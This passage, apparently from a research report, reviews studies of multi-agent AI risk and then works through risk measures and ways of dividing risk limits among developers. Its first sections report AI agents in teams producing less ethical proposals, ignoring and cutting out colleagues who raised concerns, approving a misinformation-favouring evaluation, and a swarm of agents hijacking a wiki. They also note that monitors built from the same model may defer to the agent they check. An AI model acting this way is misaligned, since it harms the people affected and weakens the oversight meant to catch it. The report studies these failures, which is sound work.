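Several recent papers warn that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of multi-agent risks some that are "entirely absent" when agents work individually, such as collusion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together as they will be deployed, over many rounds of interaction, because such failures often take time to develop. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested in isolation may form them in a network. These warnings are reasons to run experiments but are not themselves experimental results.

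The most direct experiment so far compared a model working alone with a team of copies of that model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave both the same 12 tasks. Ten were requests for business advice, based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, and two were software projects. For the business advice, the team worked as a consultancy, in which agents with different roles emailed each other and produced a joint proposal. Another model then scored each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

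With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were better for business than those of single agents but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, but 2.27 points remained when Shen and colleagues excluded the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' work less ethical, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

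The transcripts suggest why this happened. An agent that only had to search the web or project the finances rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns, but other agents ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one software project, an agent devised a way to evaluate a news recommender that favoured misinformation. A second agent, which had itself written a more balanced algorithm, approved it without objection.

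This is good evidence that testing a single copy can miss harm that a team would cause, but it is less clear how general the effect is. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a project on treating sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 in the news project. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap, in one case because the single agents scored badly too. The scores can't be converted into an ES, since they measure how objectionable a proposal is, not how much damage it would do.

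All the agents in that experiment had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a research budget. It compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everyone.

The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments tested. In one, where researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. As the number of Claude Sonnet 5 agents in a team rose from four to sixteen, the share that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

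Some of the unfinished work in these scenarios is due to scarcity rather than poor coordination. In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces), but the budget was 100 million. Each user could have finished more if the others had been absent, but no plan could have satisfied all four. The interaction loss, measured against the agents' stand-alone losses, therefore includes the effects of both scarcity and poor coordination. Comparing the agents with the coordinator isolates the effect of poor coordination, because the coordinator faced the same scarcity.

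In another environment, agents often acted without having received a colleague's message, a failure that can't occur when an agent is tested alone. Groups of users ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In 94% to 99% of the orders and bookings that teams completed, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalized them. But that agent had received the message in its working context before it acted only 47% to 67% of the time. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

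These losses are unfinished jobs and missed requests, which are far less severe than a catastrophe. They show that interaction between AI systems causes harm in ordinary use, but not how large that harm can become. Average results also provide little evidence about the worst 1% of cases.

Documented incidents involve more serious harm. Paliskara and colleagues attribute two incidents from 2026 to multi-agent systems, one involving the AI platform Hugging Face and another in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. Either would count as an interaction loss if the same agents would have done less total damage working separately, but they don't examine whether that is the case. People can also combine several models to do harmful things that no single model would have helped with.

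Some results are encouraging. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports group tests of a model trained with rewards for the whole group's performance. No agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report, even though such training might be expected to make agents put the group's success above everything else. But the model is less capable than the leading ones, and in a large group even a small failure rate may be enough to cause harm. If one signature were enough and each of 100 engineers had an independent 1% chance of signing, the probability that at least one signed would be 63%.

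### When another agent reduces harm

Adding an agent can also make a team safer or more effective. In the shared-budget scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Teams with a leader did better than teams without one at every size. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

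Leaders were much less useful for food orders and bookings. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed, 45.5% succeeded without any changes. Letting only a leader finalize the order fixed 47.4%, barely more. A simple check that stopped agents from finalizing an order until they had read all their messages fixed 73.1%. The leader didn't solve the problem because it could also act before reading its messages.

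Reviewers can miss failures for a similar reason. In Shen and colleagues' software projects, agents had to approve each other's work, but they tended to do so after running the existing tests, without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. Shen and colleagues also found that simple forms of review did not close the ethics gap. A real monitor built from the same model as the agent it checks may block far fewer failures than the 90% in the earlier example, because it makes similar errors and may defer to the agent.

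Whether letting agents talk to each other helps depends on the task. When Opus 5 teams shared a budget, messages raised their performance from 7% of the best possible result to 30%. In the clinic task, where agents could already read shared notes about each patient, Opus 5 teams rearranged appointments for 81% of urgent patients without messages and 70% with them.

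## How can the measure be changed to cover harm from interaction?

An analyst can make a risk figure cover harm from interaction by changing the loss, the risk measure, the rule for combining separate losses, or the assumption about how those losses depend on each other. These options can be compared using an earlier example, in which systems A and B each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100, and running them together adds a 0.1% chance of losing another 10,000. All three events are independent. At the 99% level, the expected shortfall (ES) of the sum of the two stand-alone losses is 101, while the ES of the total loss when the systems run together is 1,091.

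### Modelling the joint loss

The most direct option keeps ES, or any other coherent measure, and applies it to everything the systems do together:

ρ(L(A with B)) = ρ(L(A) + L(B) + I)

where I is the interaction loss. This is how Scandolo and Acerbi treat illiquid markets. In their numerical example, they simulate 100,000 possible states of a market in ten assets. For each one, they work out what a portfolio is worth to an owner who has to raise a certain amount of cash. They apply the coherent measure only to the resulting distribution of values. An analyst of AI systems would simulate states of the world with all the systems running and record the total harm in each.

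Part of this work is standard. To make failures coincide, Nagaraj and Lee borrow a model from credit risk in which each system has a score

√r × F + √(1−r) × ε

Here F is a random factor that all the systems share, ε is a random factor specific to one system, and r is a number between 0 and 1. A system fails if its score crosses a threshold. In this example, F and ε are normally distributed, and the threshold gives A and B each a 1% chance of failure. With r = 0, the failures are independent and the ES of the two stand-alone losses combined is 101. With r = 0.5, both systems fail in about 0.13% of cases and the ES is 113. With r = 1, they always fail together and the ES is 200. The ES never exceeds 200 because the shared factor affects when the separate losses occur but doesn't add to them, so the interaction loss needs its own term.

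The interaction term is hard to estimate, and the result is sensitive to it. If the true probability of the interaction were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the ES of the pair would be about 200, and if it were 1%, the ES would be about 10,000. The measured risk is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of this probability, which may have to come from a few joint tests. The number of terms also grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, which a large laboratory might manage to test, but a model with only pairwise terms misses any harm that requires three systems. Darius and colleagues use a diagram language called Agentology that could help an analyst choose which terms to include, though it doesn't supply their probabilities. Its structure diagrams show the agents in a system, and its process diagrams show step by step how a collective behaviour emerges.

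In return, this approach accounts for every kind of interaction, including helpful ones. It counts the full benefit of the monitor from an earlier example, which the bound from adding separate figures did not.

### Convex measures

Another option is to replace the coherent measure with a convex one, such as the entropic risk measure:

ρ(X) = (1/β) × log E[exp(βX)]

The number β is positive and sets how heavily large losses count. The measure approaches the expected loss as β approaches zero, and the largest possible loss as β grows.

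If β = 0.01 and a loss of 100 has a probability of 1%, the average of exp(βX) is 0.99 + 0.01 × e, or about 1.017, and the measured risk is 1.70. If the loss doubles to 200, the average is 0.99 + 0.01 × e², or about 1.064, and the risk is 6.19, which is 3.6 times as high.

The dual representation explains this increase. The entropic measure is the largest value of E_Q(X) minus a penalty, where the penalty is the relative entropy of Q (a standard measure of how far Q departs from the best estimate) divided by β. The maximizing Q raises the probability of the loss from 1% to 2.7% when the loss is 100, and to 6.9% when it is 200. Shifting probability toward a larger loss adds more to E_Q(X), so the maximum is at a more pessimistic model despite its larger penalty. This doesn't happen with ES because its set of permitted models is the same for every loss.

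The next table applies both measures to two losses of 100, each with a probability of 1%, and then adds the interaction loss.

| Combined loss | Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | ES, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| The two losses never happen together | 3.38 | 100 |
| They are independent | 3.41 | 101 |
| They always happen together | 6.19 | 200 |
| They are independent, with the interaction loss added | 9,313 | 1,091 |

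The separate entropic risks add up to 3.41, so the third row violates subadditivity. A supervisor who worries about concentration might welcome that. In the second row, however, the combined risk is exactly the sum of the separate ones. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, give the reason in one line. If X and Y are independent, then

E[exp(β(X + Y))] = E[exp(βX)] × E[exp(βY)]

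and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Their main theorem is a converse. Consider any monotone rule that depends only on the distribution of a bounded loss, gives a certain loss its own value, and is additive for independent losses. It must be a weighted average of measures of this form with different values of β (including negative values and the limiting cases).

When several people in an organization make separate decisions about independent risks, the total risk from their choices can be worse at every threshold than another total they could have chosen. Mu and colleagues prove that the organization can rule this out only if everyone uses the same measure of this kind.

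But additivity doesn't help if the analyst leaves the interaction loss out of the inputs, because the result is then 3.41 instead of 9,313. No other choice of ρ can recover the omitted loss either. The stand-alone losses of A and B never total more than 200, so monotonicity and translation invariance keep the risk of their sum at or below 200 (if a loss of zero has zero risk). This holds for every coherent or convex measure and for value-at-risk (VaR). The regulator could multiply the result by a safety factor, but choosing the right factor requires knowing the interaction loss.

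The entropic measure also has a cost of its own, which is the choice of β. The interaction loss by itself, with an expected value of 10, has a measured risk of 17 if β is 0.0001, 3,137 if β is 0.001 and 9,309 if β is 0.01. Overbeck and Schindler (2021), in *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations*, suggest deriving β for a whole system from a value β₁, β₂ and so on that the regulator assigns to each participant:

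1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + …

With two participants at 0.01 each, β is 0.005. Two identical losses that always happen together then have a combined risk of 3.41, exactly twice the risk of one. So the rule removes the extra penalty for concentration, which was the main reason for using a convex measure.

Scandolo and Acerbi object that nobody can explain in plain words what an entropic risk of 2,000 euros means. They also say that convex measures have had almost no impact in practice and that illiquid markets don't require them. The first objection is slightly unfair, because an entropic risk of 1.70 is the certain loss that a person with a particular exponential utility function would find as bad as the gamble. But this explanation means little to people who don't know whether β = 0.01 describes their own preferences, while they can understand "the average of the worst 1% of cases" without knowing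 that.

They are right that interaction doesn't require a convex measure. The case for a convex measure is strongest when everyone agrees on the size of the loss and still thinks a very large loss is disproportionately bad, as Sunstein thinks about 200 million deaths. Even then, the entropic measure is a poor choice for heavy-tailed harm, because it is infinite for any power law without a cap. Nagaraj and Lee run into this problem in a continuous-time version of their model, where the worst-case calculation amounts to an entropic risk measure. The result is finite only if prevention cuts off the largest jumps in harm.

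### Combining the losses before measuring them

After the 2008 financial crisis, economists wanted a measure for a whole banking system, in which one bank's failure can bring down others. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, proposed measures of the form

ρ(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ρ₀(Λ(X₁, …, Xₙ))

The aggregation function Λ turns the list of losses in one state of the world into a single number, the damage to the system in that state. The base measure ρ₀, which could be ES, then turns the distribution of damage across states into a risk figure. The simplest Λ is a sum, but Hoffmann, Meyer-Brandis and Svindland (2016), in *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures*, point out that a sum lets one firm's profits cancel another's losses and does not account for one firm's loss causing further losses elsewhere.

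The two 100-bed hospitals from an earlier section, each dependent on an AI system, show how another Λ can include an interaction. If the city can spare 100 beds and every two beds closed beyond that cost one life, then

Λ(x₁, x₂) = ½ × max(x₁ + x₂ − 100, 0)

where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of closed beds. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of failing and closing its hospital, and both fail together in 0.1% of cases. A single failure costs no lives, while a double failure costs 50. The worst 1% of cases contain all the double failures, so the 99% ES is 0.1 × 50, or 5 deaths. Each system on its own has an ES of zero, so the whole risk comes from the interaction.

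As a function of the two systems' failures, this measure keeps monotonicity and convexity but loses the other axioms:

- Positive homogeneity fails. If each hospital had 200 beds and the city could still spare only 100, one failure would cost 50 lives and two would cost 150. The ES would be 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 50, or 60, which is 12 times as high.
- Subadditivity fails, since 5 is more than 0 + 0.
- Translation invariance fails, because closing one more bed for certain doesn't add a fixed number of deaths.

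ES is still coherent as a measure of deaths, however. The axioms do not hold only when it is treated as a measure of failures, as was the case for portfolios in an illiquid market.

Chen and colleagues' axioms rule out this Λ. The axioms include positive homogeneity and convexity but not translation invariance, because Chen and colleagues want to allow measures based on the price of deposit insurance. They also add a new axiom, preference consistency, which compares two economies state by state. If, in every state of the world, the first economy's pattern of losses would be at least as risky as the second's were each pattern certain, then the first economy must be at least as risky overall. They prove that any measure satisfying their axioms splits into a Λ and a ρ₀, and preference consistency makes this split possible.

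In their framework, Λ must itself be monotone, convex and positively homogeneous. Convexity and positive homogeneity together make Λ subadditive, so

Λ(100, 100) ≤ Λ(100, 0) + Λ(0, 100)

Two simultaneous failures can therefore never do more damage than they would separately. This excludes the hospital example and any other case where the damage occurs only when both systems fail.

It doesn't rule out contagion. In one of their examples, a firm with a loss either pays its creditors less or receives money from the regulator. Suppose two firms each owe half of their debts to the other, and the regulator gives no money. If the first firm loses 100, it cuts its payments, which hurts the second firm, whose own cuts hurt the first firm again. The cuts settle at 133 and 67, for a total of 200, double the original loss. If both firms lose 100, the total is 400. The total cuts are strictly proportional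 to the initial losses, like the response of AI agents to their peers with λ = 0.5.

Later work relaxes the axioms. Overbeck and Schindler set out a version that requires Λ to be convex but not positively homogeneous. One of their examples penalizes the losses of critical firms exponentially. For two critical systems with non-negative losses, and with a division by γ so that small losses count at about face value, it becomes

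Λ(x₁, x₂) = (exp(γ(x₁ + x₂)) − 1)/γ

If a = exp(γx₁) − 1 and b = exp(γx₂) − 1, this equals (a + b + ab)/γ. The product ab is an interaction term because it is zero unless both systems have a loss.

Convexity still limits what Λ can express. The point (100, 100) lies halfway between (200, 0) and (0, 200), so a convex Λ can't make two moderate failures worse than the average of a double-sized failure of either system alone. That is reasonable for hospital beds, because it hardly matters which hospital the 200 missing beds belong to. It is wrong for harm that needs two different contributions. If one AI system leaks a bank's passwords and another leaks a way around its payment checks, doubling either leak may do little, but together they could empty the accounts. A simple rule for this case is

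Λ(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.98 × x₁ × x₂

which isn't convex. Hoffmann and colleagues allow such functions by requiring only that Λ be monotone and continuous. The result keeps monotonicity and preference consistency, and little else. The table compares the rules, using the failure probabilities from the hospital example, a loss of 100 per failure and γ = 0.01.

| Aggregation rule | Damage, one failure | Damage, two failures | ES, 99% | Convex | Positively homogeneous |
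|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 200 | 110 | yes | yes |
| Contagion | 200 | 400 | 220 | yes | yes |
| Hospital deaths | 0 | 50 | 5 | yes | no |
| Exponential | 172 | 639 | 219 | yes | no |
| Sum plus product | 100 | 10,000 | 1,090 | no | no |

An aggregation function Λ separates two judgements that a single risk figure combines: how bad each pattern of failures would be, and how much weight improbable patterns should get. Engineers and regulators can debate the first without agreeing on the second. But Λ is only as accurate as the judgement of the person who wrote it, and if its only inputs are stand-alone losses, it can't distinguish between states where those losses are the same. Λ(0, 0) is a single number, so it can't be 10,000 in some states and zero in others. In the example of A and B, 98% of the interaction events happen when neither system fails on its own, and no function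 of their stand-alone losses can tell those events apart from states with no harm.

Almen and Dentcheva (2025) suggest a way around this in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* by noting that the list of losses may include components that belong to the system as a whole, such as the risk that cooperating units fail to complete a common task. Adding the interaction loss as a third component, with Λ = x₁ + x₂ + I, covers A and B completely. It also turns the systemic measure back into a coherent measure of the joint loss, with the same need for joint tests.

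The order of the two steps matters as well. Almen and Dentcheva also consider measuring each unit's risk first and combining the results afterwards:

ρ(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ρ₀(ρ₁(X₁), …, ρₙ(Xₙ))

This would appeal to competing AI developers, because each would disclose one number instead of its confidential data. But it has a serious drawback. The result depends only on the distribution of each separate loss, so it is the same whether two systems always fail together or never do. Ararat and Feinstein (2025), in *Can Nash inform capital requirements?*, report a related result from their earlier work. Under a mild continuity condition, a convex measure that directly gives every bank its own capital requirement can't account for interactions between banks, because each requirement can depend only on that bank's own situation.

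Ararat and Feinstein also distinguish measures that add capital after combining the losses from measures that add it to each bank beforehand. In the last row of the table, the ES is 1,090 if the capital arrives after the damage. If it arrives early enough to absorb each system's own loss of 100 before the two losses interact, a total of 200 is enough. Overbeck and Schindler show that most measures that add capital first can be rewritten as an aggregation function Λ followed by a base measure, so the two kinds differ in what Λ describes.

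### Taking the worst case over dependence

Sometimes an analyst knows the distribution of each loss but has no idea how the losses depend on each other. A cautious response is to assume the worst. For n losses with the same distribution as X, Wang, Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2015), in *How superadditive can a risk measure be?*, define the worst-case risk per loss as

(1/n) × the largest value of ρ(X₁ + … + Xₙ) over all forms of dependence

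and examine what happens to it as n grows.

For VaR, the answer is ES. A small example shows why. Three losses are each 0 in 97% of cases and 10, 20 or 60 in 1% of cases each. At a level just above 97%, each has a VaR of 10 and an ES of about 30. The losses could depend on each other as follows:

| State (1% each) | First loss | Second loss | Third loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
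| 2 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

The total is now 90 in every bad state, so its VaR is 90, three times the sum of the separate VaRs. The arrangement spreads the largest losses evenly over the bad states, which raises the smallest bad total to the average. VaR normally doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond the threshold are, but here they all contribute to it. With only a few losses, there may be no arrangement that makes the bad totals equal, but as the number of losses grows, the worst-case VaR per loss approaches ES.

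The worst-case VaR of the total divided by the sum of the separate VaRs therefore approaches ES/VaR. For Pareto losses with a tail index α above 1, this limit is α/(α−1), or 2 when α = 2 and 11 when α = 1.1. With only two losses and α = 2, the worst ratio at very high levels was 1.41, so the worst ratio rises as systems are added.

Wang and colleagues prove the same pattern for two large classes of measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss. The first contains weighted averages of quantiles, including those that give less weight to worse losses. The second contains convex measures that assign zero risk to a loss of zero. In both classes, the worst-case risk per loss approaches the smallest coherent measure that is never below the original.

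Half of the argument is short. Suppose ρ⁺ is any subadditive measure that is never below ρ. Whatever the dependence,

ρ(X₁ + … + Xₙ) ≤ ρ⁺(X₁ + … + Xₙ) ≤ n × ρ⁺(X)

so the worst case per loss can't exceed ρ⁺(X). The harder half is to show that the worst-case measure is itself coherent.

The theorem weakens a common defence of incoherent measures. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo proposed averaging VaR over a middle range of levels, such as 99% to 99.9%, to keep a few extreme observations from distorting the estimate. When the dependence between losses is unknown, the worst case of that measure is the 99% ES, which includes those extreme observations. Someone who rejects ES because it is hard to estimate may therefore still have to estimate it.

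The entropic measure gives a much more drastic result. For a convex measure, the worst dependence is when all n losses are identical, so the risk per loss is ρ(nX)/n. With β = 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 100, this is 1.70 for one system, 3.10 for two, 54 for ten and 95 for a hundred. As the number of systems grows, it approaches 100, the largest possible loss, even if that loss has a probability of one in a million. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite. Such a figure would be almost useless to a cautious regulator of a large fleet.

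An institution that already uses ES needs no new calculation, because the worst case for ES is the sum of the separate figures. For A and B, that sum allows for the worst dependence but is still far too low. The theorem is a good argument for coherent measures, but it covers only the dependence between losses whose distributions are known. If the analyst also knows the distribution of the interaction loss, adding its ES gives the earlier bound of 1,200, which holds however the three losses depend on each other and is only 10% above the true figure. In this example, not knowing the dependence causes a much smaller error than not knowing about the interaction.

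### Which response suits which risk?

The four responses address different gaps, so an institution may need more than one of them.

| Source of the combined risk | Suitable response | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Systems share failures, and the dependence is known | Coherent measure of the joint loss | Joint probabilities of the separate losses |
| Systems share failures, and the dependence is unknown | Worst case over dependence, which for ES is the sum of the separate figures | The distribution of each loss |
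| A very large total is worse than its size suggests | Convex measure | A penalty, such as a value for β |
| Damage depends on which systems fail together | Aggregation function with a coherent base measure | A rule for the damage from each pattern of failures |
| New harm can occur when no system fails alone | Coherent measure of a joint loss that includes the interaction | Joint tests or a model of the interaction |

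The fleet of 1,000 agents in the previous section falls under several of these rows. The common shock requires a joint distribution, and the agents' responses to one another require an aggregation function, which is the total harm divided by 1 − λ. Since this function is linear, the result satisfies the axioms of Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi, apart from their choice of scale. If λ rises in a crisis, the same losses do more damage in some states than in others, so the analyst has to add the crisis to the inputs.

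## Can a limit on total risk be divided among systems and developers?

A regulator can divide a limit on total risk among systems and developers if their losses simply add up, but the division gives no protection against harm from interaction. Suppose a government decides that the 99% expected shortfall (ES) of all AI systems must not exceed 1,000 deaths a year, and gives each of ten developers a limit of 100. If X₁ to X₁₀ are the developers' losses and everyone stays within the limit, subadditivity gives

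ρ(X₁ + … + X₁₀) ≤ ρ(X₁) + … + ρ(X₁₀) ≤ 1,000

Nobody has to know how the losses depend on each other, so each developer can test its own systems without seeing anybody else's. Only the sum of the limits matters, so developers could trade parts of their limits. With value-at-risk (VaR), total risk can exceed the sum of the limits even when every developer meets its own. The two independent loans in the first section each met a VaR limit of zero, yet together they had a VaR of 100.

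The developers have to count the same harm in the same unit, and each has to estimate the distribution of its own loss correctly. If some calculate ES at the 95% level and others at 99%, the guarantee holds only at 95%, because ES never falls as the level rises.

The guarantee is also conservative. If each of the ten developers has an independent 1% chance of causing 100 deaths, each uses its whole limit, but the ES of the total is only about 144. A regulator who knew that the losses were independent could allow far more activity. But if all ten failed together, the ES would be the full 1,000, so the guarantee needs the unused 856 to hold when the regulator doesn't know how the losses are related.

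### Everyone complies and the total is still too high

Systems A and B from the earlier example would each comply with a limit of 100, but a rare interaction raises their ES to 1,091 when they run together. The two limits bound the sum of the stand-alone losses, which leaves out the harm from the interaction.

Tightening the limits hardly helps. If both developers halve their system's probability of failure, each stand-alone ES falls to 50, but the ES of the pair falls only from 1,091 to 1,090. The interaction still contributes 1,000, and separate failures are still common enough to fill the rest of the worst 1% of cases.

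### The Euler rule

A regulator who has measured the total may want to attribute part of it to each developer, for example to set fees or decide who must cut back. The usual method in finance is the Euler rule, which sets each part's share equal to its average loss in the cases where the total is extreme. For continuous losses and ES, *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) gives the share of part i as

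E[Xᵢ | X ≥ VaR(X)]

where X is the total loss. Here is an invented example with 100 equally likely cases. Two developers, C and D, cause losses in seven of them and none in the other 93.

| Case | Loss from C | Loss from D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 7 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The 95% ES of the total is the average of the first five cases, 72. In those cases C loses 48 on average and D loses 24, so these are their shares. Neither share exceeds the corresponding stand-alone ES, which is 54 for C and 28 for D. This is because C's average loss over any five cases can't exceed its average over its own five worst, and the same is true of D.

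Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, defines the Euler share more generally as the rate at which the total risk rises when one part grows slightly. If C and D both grow by 1%, the total loss grows by 1%, and under positive homogeneity the measured risk also grows by 1%, or 0.72. C's growth contributes 0.48 and D's contributes 0.24, so the shares add up to the total. Tasche shows that, for smooth risk measures, this is guaranteed only if the measure is positively homogeneous.

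The entropic measure from the previous section lacks this property. With β = 0.01, a 1% chance of losing 100 has a risk of 1.70, but the risk rises at a rate of 2.67 as the loss is scaled up. If this loss were the entire portfolio, the rule would assign it 2.67, which is 57% more than the total risk.

For smooth, positively homogeneous measures, the condition that no part is assigned more than its stand-alone risk is equivalent to subadditivity. A more obvious method is to assign each developer the amount it adds to the total, but under such measures this leaves part of the risk unassigned. Without D, the ES would be 54 instead of 72, so D would be assigned 18. Without C, it would be 28, so C would be assigned 44. The remaining 10 would be assigned to nobody.

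Euler shares also indicate which developers should expand. If C's benefits divided by its share of the risk, 48, exceed the total benefits divided by the total risk, 72, then a small expansion by C raises the total benefit per unit of risk. Tasche proves that no other shares always indicate this correctly. But he also reports that estimates of Euler shares are very volatile. Each estimate is an average over the few worst cases, so a single unusual case can shift much of the allocated risk from one developer to another.

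### Dividing 1,091

The two conditions that the Euler rule met for C and D cannot both hold for A and B under any rule. If neither system is assigned more than its stand-alone ES of 100, their shares total at most 200, which leaves at least 891 of the 1,091 unassigned. Splitting that remainder equally would raise each system's share to about 546, more than five times its stand-alone risk.

The equal split matches the Shapley value, a well-known rule from game theory that averages the risk a participant adds over every possible order of arrival. A adds 100 if it arrives before B and 991 if it arrives after, so its average is about 546. Assigning each system the risk it adds when it arrives last would give both a share of 991, and those shares add up to almost twice the combined risk. The same method assigned too little to C and D.

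A's developer could reasonably object to the equal split, because its charge rises from 100 to 546 on the day B launches, although A has not changed. The interaction may also exist only because B stores passwords carelessly. The Shapley value would still split the extra harm equally, because that harm disappears if either system is absent. Charging the newcomer 991 would give it a strong reason to avoid the interaction, but would protect whichever developer happened to launch first.

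Tasche warns that the argument for the Euler rule depends heavily on the total loss being the sum of the parts' losses. One way to meet this condition is to treat the interaction loss as a third part. The Euler rule then assigns 1,000 to the interaction and about 46 to each system (dividing tied cases evenly), and no part exceeds its stand-alone ES. But no company owns the interaction, so somebody still has to decide how to assign its 1,000 to companies.

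Bernardi, Cerqueti and Palestini (2018) faced a similar problem with financial contagion in *Allocation of risk capital in a cost cooperative game*. They object that the standard theory of coherent measures ignores the system institutions belong to, which may itself become unstable. Their method calculates how much the ES of safe institutions changes when a group of others is in distress, then uses the Shapley value to divide the effect among the group's members. They apply it to eight eurozone countries from 2008 to 2014, with Germany as the safe one, using market data on the cost of insuring each government's debt. No comparable data exist for AI systems, and ten systems would require a risk figure for each of 1,023 possible groups.

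### Stability or good incentives

If there is no interaction loss, a stable division always exists, meaning one that assigns the whole risk without charging any group more than the group's own risk. For three losses, half of each pair's total adds up to the overall total:

X + Y + Z = ½(X + Y) + ½(X + Z) + ½(Y + Z)

Subadditivity and positive homogeneity imply that the risk of all three together is at most half the sum of the three pairs' risks. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) states the general theorem that a stable division exists if and only if a family of such inequalities holds. The Euler rule gives a stable division. According to *Capital allocation and risk appetite under Solvency II framework* (2015), Buch and Dorfleitner proved that, for any coherent measure, the rule also assigns a part whose loss is certain exactly that loss.

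Csóka and Pintér (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation* that no rule for dividing risk under coherent measures always satisfies both stability and a second condition, strong monotonicity. Under strong monotonicity, the charge to a division of a firm must not rise if neither its own risk nor the risk it adds to any group of other divisions increases.

Their example has three divisions and uses the largest possible loss as the risk measure. The table adds a guaranteed loss of 1 to each division to avoid negative numbers.

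| Group | Group's own risk | Shapley charge | Stable charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Division 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Division 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Divisions 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Divisions 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Divisions 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.17 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley charges for divisions 1 and 2 add up to 1.17, although their joint risk is only 1. The last column shows the only stable charges. Stable charges for divisions 1 and 2 can total at most 1, so division 3's charge must be the other 1. By the same argument, division 1's charge must also be 1, which leaves 0 for division 2.

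Csóka and Pintér also show that the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the full risk, treats equivalent divisions equally and is strongly monotone. They cite simulations with three or four divisions in which this rule was unstable in about 40% to 60% of randomly generated cases. *Fair risk allocation in illiquid markets* (Csóka, 2017) finds much the same conflict where selling assets is costly.

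This matters to a regulator because developers know more about their systems than anyone else does. In another of Csóka and Pintér's examples, one of five divisions reports a result that is worse by 3 in a single state of the world, and every stable rule lowers that division's charge by 1. A developer might exploit a stable rule in the same way, by making its system look more dangerous.

The choice is easier when interaction makes the total risk exceed the sum of the stand-alone risks, as with A and B. No stable division exists in that case, so a regulator can choose the Shapley value for its better incentives without giving up stability. The regulator must still estimate every group's risk, which is difficult.

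### CENTRY's three budgets

CENTRY, the monitoring system that Banerjee and Raju designed, divides the risk of one AI system among its parts instead of among developers. Banerjee and Raju write

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(models)

and give each component a budget, so that the three budgets add up to the total allowable risk B. Requiring every component to stay within its own budget is stricter than requiring the sum to stay below B, because a component can't use up another's unspent allowance.

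The "≈" matters because the components may interact. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this and say that their calibration procedure has to account for the effects in the three figures. They also state that R stays below B only if the budget leaves room for any positive decomposition error. Suppose the budgets are 40, 30 and 30, and the components measure 38, 28 and 29. Each component is within its budget and their sum is 95, but if the true risk is 10 higher than the sum, R is 105 and exceeds the total budget of 100. To allow for an error of 10, the three budgets should add up to at most 90.

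The decomposition error plays the same role here as the interaction loss between systems. It is arguably more dangerous in CENTRY, because R is expected harm and so has no diversification benefit to offset an error. The expected loss is 1 for A alone, 1 for B alone, and 12 for the two together.

Estimating the error is harder than reserving room for it. Banerjee and Raju say the system's behaviour alone may not reveal each component's separate effect. They suggest an extended version could add components and interaction terms for several AI systems. However, the three budgets do not show how to divide a limit among competing developers.

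### Limits in current rules

By late 2026, the European Union had a detailed test for whether the risk from an advanced AI model is acceptable, but the test applies to one model at a time. It is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories specify their own acceptance criteria, then decide whether to proceed based on the risks "stemming from the model". Enforcement of the Act's rules for such models was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

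CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk, though they must do so in advance. The code also requires them to define risk tiers by what a model can do. A tier such as "can give a novice useful help with a known pathogen" is not a number of deaths, so nobody can add one developer's tier to another's, and the sum-of-limits guarantee does not apply.

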